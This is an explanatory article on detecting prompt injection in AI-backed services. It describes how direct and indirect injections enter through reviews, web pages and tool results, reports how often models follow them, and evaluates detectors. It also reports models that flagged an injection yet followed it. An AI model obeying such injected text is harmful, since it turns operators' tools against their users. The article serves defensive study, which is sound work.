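# Detecting prompt injection and malicious queries in AI-backed services

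## What prompt injection is and how a request moves through an AI-backed service

Prompt injection is text crafted to make an AI model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. It threatens AI-backed services, which are applications where a language model answers requests with the help of other services such as search, databases and tools. Examples include a shop's support assistant and a program that summarises a person's email. Simon Willison, a software developer, introduced the term for attacks on applications built on the model GPT-3, in which people typed text that overrode the operator's instructions. Kai Greshake and colleagues then showed in 2023 that an attacker can inject instructions without typing anything into the application, by leaving the text in a web page or document that the application will read later. *A Layered Security Framework Against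 Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. It also reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models.

An operator who wants to catch an injection can examine the text going into the model, the model's internal activity, the actions specified in the model's output, and the records that machines keep while carrying out those actions. It is easiest to see where each kind of evidence comes from by following a request that contains no attack.

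### A harmless request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a customer of an online shop opens the support chat and asks whether she can still return headphones she bought three weeks ago.

Her message first reaches a gateway, the program at the front of the service, which checks that she has logged in and gives the request an identifier. The trace, a timed record of the request's steps through the services that handle it, starts here. The application then searches the shop's document store for text relevant to her question and gets back, say, five passages: two from the returns policy, one from a help page and two from other customers' reviews of the headphones. Searching a document store and giving the results to the model before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Next, the application assembles the prompt by joining the operator's standing instructions (the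 system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the five passages and her question into one long text.

The model reads all of it and produces a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something, in this case to look up the customer's order record. The application runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The prompt now contains both the purchase date and the thirty-day policy, and the model writes a reply telling her she has nine days left.

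Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide much the same path into eight stages in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. In their account, the application also requests a list of available tools from a tool server before it calls the model, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. They also point out that the middle stages can loop. An agent working on a long task may go from model to tool and back many times before it replies, and each pass adds text that someone else may have written.

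| Step | Where attacker-written text can enter | Records the step leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The user's message | Time, account, message size, start of the trace |
| Retrieval | Any document an outsider can write or edit, such as a review, a support ticket or an indexed web page | Search terms; identifiers, ranks and sources of the returned documents; a hash of each passage |
| Prompt assembly | Nothing new enters, though outside text now sits beside the operator's instructions | The full prompt and the order of its parts |
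| Model | Nothing new enters | The model's output, its length, the response time |
| Tool call | The tool's description and the tool's result | Tool name, arguments and result; the tool service's own log |
| Reply | Nothing new enters, though a stored reply can return as conversation history | The text sent, end of the trace |

Attackers can also submit text outside the chat box. Anyone with an account can post a review, and the order record may have a free-text field for delivery notes. For retrieval, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the document identifiers, ranks, provenance and hashes listed in the table. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text changes, so an investigator can tell later whether someone altered a passage after the shop indexed it. For tool results, they recommend checking the shape of the data, since a paragraph of prose in a field meant to hold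 "yes" or "no" is worth investigating. Their position paper argues for keeping these records but does not establish how many attacks the records would catch.

In this field, application-layer evidence means prompts, model messages, tool descriptions and tool calls. System-level telemetry, the layer below, records what the machines and services did. It includes resource metrics, service logs and system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or make a network connection. Both layers can contain content, which is the text that passed between the parties, and metadata, which describes the exchange through names, counts, sizes and times. An operator who keeps only metadata, perhaps for privacy reasons, still has some evidence for every row of the table but doesn't have the text of the injection.

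### One stream of text

A customer's review should not control a shop's software, and in a conventional program it rarely can, because the program only stores the review and displays it. Conventional software does have injection attacks. In the best known, SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form and carelessly written code runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

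Language models have no equivalent. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the model receives the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the user's message as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and has no mechanism at run time for telling trusted instructions from untrusted content. Developers can train a model on what researchers call an instruction hierarchy, which gives the system prompt more weight and improves resistance to conflicting instructions from less trusted sources. Operators can also mark the different parts with special delimiters, which work to the extent that the model has learned to treat them as boundaries. Both methods make the model more likely to follow the trusted instructions, but neither gives the operator the guarantee that a database developer has.

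It is also hard to remove this tendency completely through training, because people want these models to follow instructions they find in text. Perez and Ribeiro, whom Ahmed and colleagues credit with the first systematic study, concluded that no training objective then known could remove the weakness without also damaging legitimate instruction-following. For example, the support assistant may retrieve a returns policy stating that customers must enclose the receipt. That statement is grammatically an instruction in retrieved data, and the assistant would be useless if it ignored it.

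Prompt injection is related to an older problem in computer security, the "confused deputy", which Norm Hardy described in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept its usage statistics. The system's billing file was in the same directory. A user who wasn't allowed to change that file gave its name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler got its authority from one party and the file name from another, and it had no way to match the write to the right permissions. The support assistant is in a similar position if the operator has enabled it to issue refunds and a stranger's review supplies the request for one.

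The comparison holds less well for the remedy. Hardy's answer was to attach permissions to requests, so that a file name from the user would carry only the user's rights. That works because a compiler handles the file name as a separate item. A language model's decision to call the refund tool depends on the whole prompt, and it's not clear which part should carry the stranger's rights. The operator can still limit the deputy's powers from outside, for instance by letting the refund tool act only on the logged-in customer's purchases. Without such a limit, the refund service receives a well-formed call with valid credentials, and its log may look the same as it would for a refund the customer requested.

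### Who writes the text and who sends the query

In direct injection, the attacker is a user of the service and places the text in their own query. For example, an attacker might type a message into the shop's chat to extract the confidential system prompt.

In indirect injection, the attacker and the user are different people. The attacker puts the text, possibly weeks in advance, into data that the service reads while handling a request, such as a web page, a document or a tool result. The query usually comes from someone who doesn't know the text is there. The woman asking about her headphones could be that person, if one of the two reviews contained an injection. Ahmed and colleagues consider indirect injection more serious than direct injection for three reasons: a filter that inspects only the user's message misses the text; models often treat retrieved content as trustworthy because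 it arrives through the operator's own system; and one poisoned document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. If a user pastes a stranger's email containing an injection into the chat box, the case falls between the two types, because the text is in the query, as in direct injection, but the user is a victim.

A jailbreak is a query crafted to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid. As in direct injection, the user writes and sends it, but a jailbreak works against the limits that the developer trained into the model. It can therefore succeed on a bare model with no operator instructions and no retrieved data. In practice the categories overlap. Ahmed and colleagues count attempts to give the model a new, unrestricted persona as direct injection and leave other jailbreaks out of their study. Researchers who search web pages for injections find that many contain jailbreak-style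 wording. A detector's score therefore depends partly on what its makers counted as an attack.

### Injections on the open web

For several years, most evidence about indirect injection came from laboratories. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for it on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches by grouping and manual review. They added pages from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines. In all, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

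Only 12,075 of the injections, on 9,676 pages, came from the crawl of 1.2 billion URLs, or about eight pages per million URLs. The rest came from targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, which are weak evidence of how common injections are. The pages found in the crawl were concentrated on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections from all sources.

About 70% of the 15,387 sit in places that a browser never displays, such as comments, metadata and the headers that a web server sends ahead of the page. Headers alone carry roughly half. Khodayari and colleagues put the non-visible share at 87% when they include text hidden by the page's styling. This is good evidence that the writers meant the text for machines. It may still not reach a model, because a service that passes only the text of a page to its model will drop the headers.

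Most of the writers are not attackers in the usual sense either. In the Common Crawl portion, site operators put 80.6% of the injections on their own pages, and user comments account for 1.8%. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the prompts by purpose, placing some in more than one category. The largest group, 8,894 prompts, is meant to disrupt processing, mostly by asking for junk output. Many prompts are defensive, including 4,093 meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 meant to make a bot reveal itself. There are 1,521 that promote a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13, on ten hosts, that are meant to extract secrets or a system prompt.

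The researchers also tested whether models follow injected instructions. They took 100 distinct prompts, gave the page containing each one to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, about 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading pages stripped down to plain text. Stripping removes the markup that would have shown the instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like ordinary content. The rate fell to 0.2% on raw server responses, but a quarter of those runs failed outright because the pages were too long for some models. In six cases, a model correctly identified the injection but still followed it.

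Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't measure harm. Random numbers in a summary are a nuisance, and the models in the summarisation test had no tools that would let them cause a security breach, such as forwarding a mailbox. They also describe their count as a lower bound, because a search for known English phrases misses reworded text, other languages, images, and pages that show one version to crawlers and another to AI agents. The search also misses most material behind a login, where support and email assistants do much of their reading. The study does show that people put instructions for AI models on many real web pages and often leave them there. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection then. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November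 2025 and February 2026.

### How often current models comply

Most injected prompts on the web are crude and static. Developers test their models against attacks built to succeed, and they report that the models have improved quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model as the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. But it also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings.

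The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from Opus 5's July 2026 system card. On a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 controlled a web browser in Anthropic's software, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios.

Zero out of 129 is an excellent result, but the sample is small. By the usual statistical rule, it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in scenarios like those tested, and attackers may use others. The test conditions matter just as much as the sample size. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports the equivalent numbers for Opus 4.8, from May 2026. The product's additional safeguards reduced the success rate of individual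 attempts on the browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. When Anthropic also switched off the model's extended reasoning, no attempts succeeded in any of the 129 environments. So the older model could also reach zero in the right configuration, and most of the protection in that product came from the safeguards around the model.

Comparing developers is harder. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives only one injection result, a robustness score against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to a user's outside accounts and data. That score can't be compared with a success rate for browser attacks. And a service's operator may not be using a leading model. In tests on the much older GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, Ahmed and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time when there were no defenses. A shop that runs its assistant on a small,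 cheap model should expect a rate closer to that than to 2%.

Security specialists mostly doubt that better models will fully solve prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a June 2026 talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works at the security company Pillar Security. Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem because models process everything as one sequence and nothing reliably enforces privilege boundaries within it. This was his own judgement, not a formal OWASP position. According to SuperAlign, a personal website and thus a second-hand source, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that the problem may never be fully solved at the model level because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions. The Decoder notes that OpenAI made a similar admission in December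 2025.

These statements and the low success rates are compatible. A model can resist nearly every attack in a test even though nothing in its design guarantees that it will resist the next one, and a service that handles millions of requests will face many more attacks. Poireault reports that Fogel advised assuming that some injections will get through, limiting what an agent can do afterwards, and monitoring its behaviour at the speed at which it acts. A popular rule of thumb is that injection becomes critically dangerous when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Fogel thought this rule was useful for limiting damage but incomplete, since researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the three.

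### Measuring a detector

A typical detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate, which is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases flagged.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds in a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Because it includes thresholds that would flag half of all customers, a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at a false-positive rate acceptable to an operator.

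What an operator can live with depends on how rare attacks are. Here is an illustrative case, with made-up numbers. A service handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 carry injections. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 attacks, and it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, which is 999. Of the 1,089 alarms, about 8% are real. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that carry an injection, then

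share of alarms that are real = (*p* × true-positive rate) / (*p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate).

On a test set made up half of attacks and half of harmless requests, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, because the mix of cases has changed even though its two rates have not. The formula also shows that, on the imaginary traffic, reducing false positives would help more than catching more attacks. Catching all 100 attacks with the same false-positive rate would raise the share of correct alarms only to 9%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Ahmed and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 4.8% for their own layered defence, which would mean about 4,800 false alarms on that traffic.

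The web study is a real example of the same effect. Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl for phrases specific to prompt injection, but confirmed only 12,075 of the 27,860 matches, or 43%. Many of the matches that reviewers rejected came from tutorials, documentation, code samples and news articles about prompt injection.

A false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a case. If a detector checks each retrieved passage separately, with a 1% false-positive rate per passage, a harmless request that retrieves five passages has nearly a 5% chance of setting off at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Two papers can therefore report the same 1% rate for detectors that create very different workloads for the person who reads the alarms.

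## Detectors that read the query and the retrieved text

The most common detectors examine text before the model acts on it. An operator can place one at the gateway to check the user's message, after retrieval to check each passage, or just before the model to check the whole prompt. When the detector flags something, the service may refuse the request, drop the passage or ask a person to review it. Detectors range from phrase lists to full language models, and the slower ones generally take more of the meaning into account.

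### Pattern rules

A pattern rule searches text for a listed phrase or for a match to a regular expression, which describes a family of similar phrases. Usually the text either matches or doesn't, but some systems add up points for several matches and compare the total with a threshold. The check takes very little computation. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, timed a filter of this kind at under a millisecond per passage. The signature-matching stage of the defence in *CAITLYN* (2026) takes 0.01 seconds.

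Rai's filter caught 68.8% of the attacks in a synthetic test set and flagged 12.9% of the harmless passages. Rules do worse when an injection avoids stock phrases. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports tests on three outside benchmarks, with more than 8,000 attacks in total, and estimates that pattern matching can catch at most 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections. Khodayari and colleagues found that rules also raise false alarms on text about prompt injection.

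An operator can also use rules to clean retrieved text instead of judging it. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a collection of 6,200 social-media-style pages, many with instructions hidden from readers, and had models answer questions from them. Without protection, the models followed the injected instruction in 24.9% of cases on average across five kinds of hiding place. Removing hidden page elements and risky attributes cut that to 13.1%. The rate fell to 4.7% when Guo and Wei also normalised unusual characters and required the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence. Removing the hidden elements added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second.

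Of the attacks that still worked, 49% used instructions in the visible body of the page. A cleaning rule can't remove those unless it can tell an attack from ordinary prose. Cleaning also raises no alert, so an operator who wants to know about attacks has to log what the cleaner removed.

### Trained classifiers and PromptShield

A classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled as harmless or as attacks. Most are small language models, with between 60 million and a few hundred million parameters. They give each text a score between 0 and 1, and by default usually flag anything above 0.5. Many accept only 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, so a long document is either cut off or split into overlapping pieces and given the highest score of any piece. Classifiers are fast. Two of those in Rai's tests took 6 and 13 milliseconds per passage when run in batches.

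In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) objected to the default threshold because it treats false alarms and missed attacks as equally bad, which makes little sense when attacks are rare. They proposed choosing a target false-positive rate first, such as 1% or 0.1%. The developer then scores labelled examples with the detector, calculates the true-positive and false-positive rates at each possible threshold, and picks the threshold whose false-positive rate is closest to the target.

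They also built a suitable training set of 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks, which includes ordinary chat as well as prompts that applications assemble. Chat rarely contains an injection from a third party, but a model provider that screens all its traffic will receive an enormous amount of chat, and a detector trained without any may flag it as an attack.

The largest version of PromptShield, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 65.3% at 0.1%. The best earlier detectors caught 20.4% and 9.4% at those rates. One of them, Meta's PromptGuard, caught only 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. The test examples came from datasets that Jacob and colleagues had kept out of training.

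The smallest version of PromptShield, with 61 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 7.6% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Larger models mostly did better, but detection did not always improve with size. A model with 223 million parameters caught 70.7% of attacks, while one with 751 million caught 55.6%. To catch 94.8%, an operator has to run an 8-billion-parameter model on every request.

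Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds using the evaluation data, which an operator could not do, and they acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. They also left out multi-turn conversations and function calling, so the results provide little evidence about agents that read tool output.

### What followed PromptShield

Later work has concentrated on agents. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the kinds of records, lists and confirmations that agents receive from their tools. The material came from AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel and banking tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu replayed those calls without any attack, so every output was certain to be harmless, then replayed them with injections planted and labelled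 any output that changed as injected.

At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged from 0% to 93% of the harmless outputs. PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password change. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, and because a single flagged output can stop a task, these flags would have halted 59.8% of the tasks.

Liu then compared how many attacks each detector caught when the threshold allowed 1% false positives. A good score on one benchmark hardly predicted a good score on another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code answers, but 2.1% on AgentDojo. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72.2% on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench.

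Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs and 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but those 53 appeared only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on an instruction's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unlike the training data. The best detector on both agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests. It caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench, with almost no false alarms, but only 37.7% on BIPIA.

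Detectors have improved, at least for operators who can match the detector to the text. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% and 57.9% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks and flagged at most 0.6% of harmless outputs. Liu did not test PromptShield, so it's unclear whether it would still reach 94.8% on tool outputs.

Other recent tests are less encouraging. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) pooled several datasets and found that every method caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The pool was deliberately difficult, with one dataset containing only harmless examples and another only attacks. Still, none of the methods was fit to block requests unsupervised. Like Jacob and colleagues, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking prompts by risk from deciding which to block. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) adds that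 most evaluations still report only an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and that this hides the false alarms an operator must handle.

### A second language model as judge

An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection. The model receives the text, instructions on what to look for and sometimes the user's request, and it replies yes or no. To get a score that could be checked against a threshold, Liu compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply.

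The operator needs no training data and can change the judge by editing its instructions. Results depend heavily on their wording, so any comparison of judges with classifiers is partly a test of how the judge's prompt was written. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gave the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model four versions of the instructions. With a plain request, the model caught 11.0% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. Adding three worked examples raised those figures to 46.0% and 3.5%. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised them to 93.0% and 18.9%, and this version flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

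Stronger models do well in some tests. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), a small Gemini model caught 86.8% of attacks, compared with 73.6% for a model specialised for safety screening, although a larger share of the Gemini model's alarms were false. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested detectors on legal contracts, whose binding language makes them hard for a classifier. On a paired version of AUROC, Anthropic's Opus model scored 1.000 and its cheaper Haiku model 0.982, while the best trained classifier scored 0.814. In Liu's test, however, smaller judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters did worse than the best classifiers, catching 54% to 78% of the injections in tool outputs at a 1% false-positive rate.

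Judges are slow. In *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), GPT-4o took about 1.46 seconds per request, flagged 2.1% of harmless requests and missed 11.8% of attacks. The judge in *CAITLYN* took 3.7 to 5.0 seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent per text. It raised no false alarms but caught as few as half the attacks, depending on the dataset. If the shop assistant retrieves five passages and the judge checks them one after another at GPT-4o's speed, the customer waits about seven seconds longer. Checking them at the same time removes most of the wait but still requires five calls.

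Several groups therefore use the expensive judge only part of the time. *Send a SCOUT First* describes a scheduler that picks a detector for each request and reduces the average delay to 0.88 seconds. For the contracts, Haiku checked every document and a frontier model reviewed only those that Haiku flagged. The combination caught 90.0% of attacks with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for every document. This arrangement removes the cheap judge's false alarms, but the frontier model never receives the attacks that the cheap judge missed.

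### Why the query alone is not enough

No filter at the gateway can catch an injection in a review that the search retrieves later, because the filter checks only the customer's question about her headphones, which is harmless. Rai confirmed this by blanking out the retrieved text, which cut a detector's catch rate from 99.4% of attacks to zero. This was inevitable, because every attack in Rai's data was in the retrieved text.

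Moving the filter to the retrieved text creates another difficulty, because ordinary documents are full of instructions. Rai gives the example of a sentence telling the reader to delete all previous output. In the manual for a disk utility, the sentence describes a step that the user may well have asked about. In a news snippet retrieved to answer a question about current events, it is out of place and probably aimed at the assistant. A detector that scores the sentence by itself must get one of these cases wrong, because they differ only in the surrounding text, the user's purpose and the writer's intended reader.

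Giving a detector more context doesn't automatically fix this. Rai cites work by She and colleagues in which adding harmless retrieved documents changed the verdict of Llama Guard, Meta's general safety classifier, in roughly 8% to 11% of cases.

### nokast-secureRAG: the query and the passage as a pair

Rai designed nokast-secureRAG to judge the query and the retrieved text together. It is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion parameters. It runs on the operator's own hardware, between the retriever and the model that writes the answer. Given a query and a passage, it writes a short explanation and then one of three labels: safe, suspicious or malicious instruction.

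For training data, Rai had a 35-billion-parameter model write 5,233 labelled pairs of queries and passages. The attacks among them were attempts to override instructions, plant misleading content, redefine the assistant's role or extract personal data. A 120-billion-parameter model from a different family then labelled each pair without access to the first label, and the two labels matched for 95.0% of the pairs. Rai trained the small model on 3,835 of the matching pairs and tested it on 659 others.

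A separate test targeted the manual-and-news problem with 120 "flip pairs". Each pair puts the same sentence in two passages, one where it is legitimate and one where it hijacks the assistant. A detector passes only if it labels both passages correctly.

| Detector | Input | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | Flip pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | Query and passage | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |
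| Same model before fine-tuning | Query and passage | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| ProtectAI classifier | Passage | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | Passage | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Passage | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Regular expressions | Passage | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |

Prompt Guard shows why catching attacks isn't enough. It caught nine in ten attacks by flagging most inputs, including ordinary how-to text, so it failed nearly all the flip pairs.

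It's less clear how much of nokast-secureRAG's advantage comes from reading the query. The ProtectAI classifier passed more than half the flip pairs without it, presumably because the rest of the passage often reveals the attack. When Rai hid the query from nokast-secureRAG on the main test, it still caught 98.7% of attacks, and its false-positive rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. With 342 harmless cases, that is about four more false alarms. Giving it the wrong query raised the rate to 8.5%. Rai interprets this to mean that the passage provides most of the signal and the query helps in ambiguous cases. That seems right, but the labels are also least reliable in those cases. The larger model disagreed with labels in about half the flip pairs, and Rai scored that test using the labels from the model that wrote the pairs.

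The main results also come from test cases written by the same model that wrote the training cases. The surrounding documents differ, but some attack templates appear in both sets. Rai ran a separate test on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, an outside benchmark of documents containing invented facts. nokast-secureRAG flagged two of them (0.7%), whereas the model had flagged 14.3% before fine-tuning. Rai considers these attacks out of scope because the passages contain false statements but no instructions. That is fair under the definition of prompt injection used here, but an operator worried about planted misinformation would need a different defense.

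The detector took a median of 404 milliseconds for a single request, or 293 with faster serving software, both above Rai's target of 100. It spends most of that time writing the explanation that precedes the label. The detector works only in English, and the test included only six "suspicious" cases, of which it labelled one correctly.

### BrowseSafe++: the same page in different forms

A detector can receive a web page as HTML, as Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks), as a screenshot, or as an accessibility tree, the structured outline that browsers give screen readers. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the format matters. Several of them work at Perplexity, an AI search company, and most of their material came from the company's browser agent.

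The benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, each with one page that contains an injection and the same page without it. A detector therefore can't succeed by learning which topics attacked pages tend to cover. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a real page that the agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy and checked that the injection remained in all four views.

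Chen and colleagues tested sixteen general models as judges, all with the same instructions. They also trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of 0.8-billion-parameter classifiers, one for text and one for screenshots. Each cell in the table below gives the share of attacks caught, then the false-positive rate. The first figure follows from the accuracy and false-positive rates they report, since half the test pages contain an injection.

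| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% | 93% / 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21.0% | 97% / 21.2% | 97% / 19.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% / 45.9% | 88% / 33.3% | 90% / 26.4% | 83% / 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95% / 48.4% | 72% / 28.8% | 90% / 39.5% | 25% / 6.7% |

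The strongest judges' results varied fairly little across the text views, but they flagged at least one in eight harmless pages. The view mattered much more for small models. GPT-5.4 nano caught nearly every attack in HTML but also flagged almost half the clean pages. In screenshots, it caught only a quarter of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard had more than five times as many false positives on Markdown as on HTML. With a stricter threshold, chosen to keep false positives near 1%, it caught about 97% of attacks in HTML, but 84% in Markdown and 83% in the accessibility tree.

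Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the frontier models, 3.8% to 4.8%, but missed more attacks than GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to give a verdict on 25% to 30% of the pages. An operator has to decide how to treat these refusals, and counting them as alarms raised the model's false-positive rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%.

A model may also miss an attack in one view and catch it in another. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view, and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three text views counted. But counting any alarm also means accepting the false alarms from all three views.

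BrowseSafe-Guard is also far cheaper, at about 18 cents per thousand pages against $19 to $181 for the frontier models, and it takes 81 to 213 milliseconds per page. But its accuracy should be read with the same caution as PIGuard's score on BIPIA, because it trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection. The way Chen and colleagues selected the injections may also inflate all the detectors' scores. A classifier and a set of text patterns first picked out suspicious pages, and three frontier models, including GPT-5.5, then voted on whether each contained an injection. Attacks that all of these missed would be missing from the benchmark.

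A model can follow an injection even when it is able to detect it. Chen and colleagues had fifteen of the models carry out a task on each attacked page, then checked whether the same model had flagged the injection in a separate detection test. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had also flagged it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. These figures count even a partial or unsuccessful move towards the attacker's goal as following. Even so, an operator can't assume that an agent will resist every injection it can recognise, so there is a case for running the check as a separate step before the agent reads the page.

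When BrowseSafe-Guard screened pages for an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 6.9% of the clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

### Surface cues and false alarms

Many of these false alarms occur because most attacks in the training data share some superficial feature. A model can do well in training by reacting to that feature, but it will then react to harmless text that has it too. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with inputs that contained no attacks.

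Li and colleagues first tested whether a question's position affects whether a model answers it. They used Llama 3 and Mistral models trained to resist injections with StruQ or SecAlign, rather than separate detectors. Each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions, and they counted how often the model failed to answer each. On general-knowledge questions, Mistral with SecAlign failed to answer 1.1% of the questions that came first and 89.6% of those that came second. Without the defence, both rates were under 3%. Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones, but this result is harder to interpret because the Llama prompts put the second question in a separate input field, and StruQ deliberately trains a model to disregard instructions in its data field. The Mistral prompts kept both questions in the main instruction, so they are better evidence that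 the model used position as a false cue.

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues ran five detectors on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, then removed the words and ran them again. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 53.9% of the prompts with the words and 23.8% without them. For Prompt Guard 2, the rate fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, dropped only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so something else about the prompts must have triggered it. The larger gap that Li and colleagues emphasise for Lakera Guard, 49 percentage points, compares these prompts with a different set of harmless ones, so it also reflects other differences between the two sets.

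They also report that defended models lose accuracy on topics absent from their training. Under SecAlign, Mistral's average across three exams fell from 23.3% to 10.1%. But most of the averages they give match those from the two-question experiment, so the drop may again be due to the position effect.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless training examples that look like attacks, though they say it's unclear how this would affect the number of attacks caught. Two of the projects above have tried something similar. When Jacob and colleagues added ordinary chat to PromptShield's training data, false alarms on chat fell significantly. But on application prompts, at the strictest threshold, the share of attacks caught also fell, from 70.9% to 53.7%.

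BrowseSafe-Guard takes the idea further by training on each attacked page alongside its clean twin. Besides the usual penalty for a wrong label, the training adds

λ · log(1 + exp(*m* − *f*(attacked page) + *f*(clean page))),

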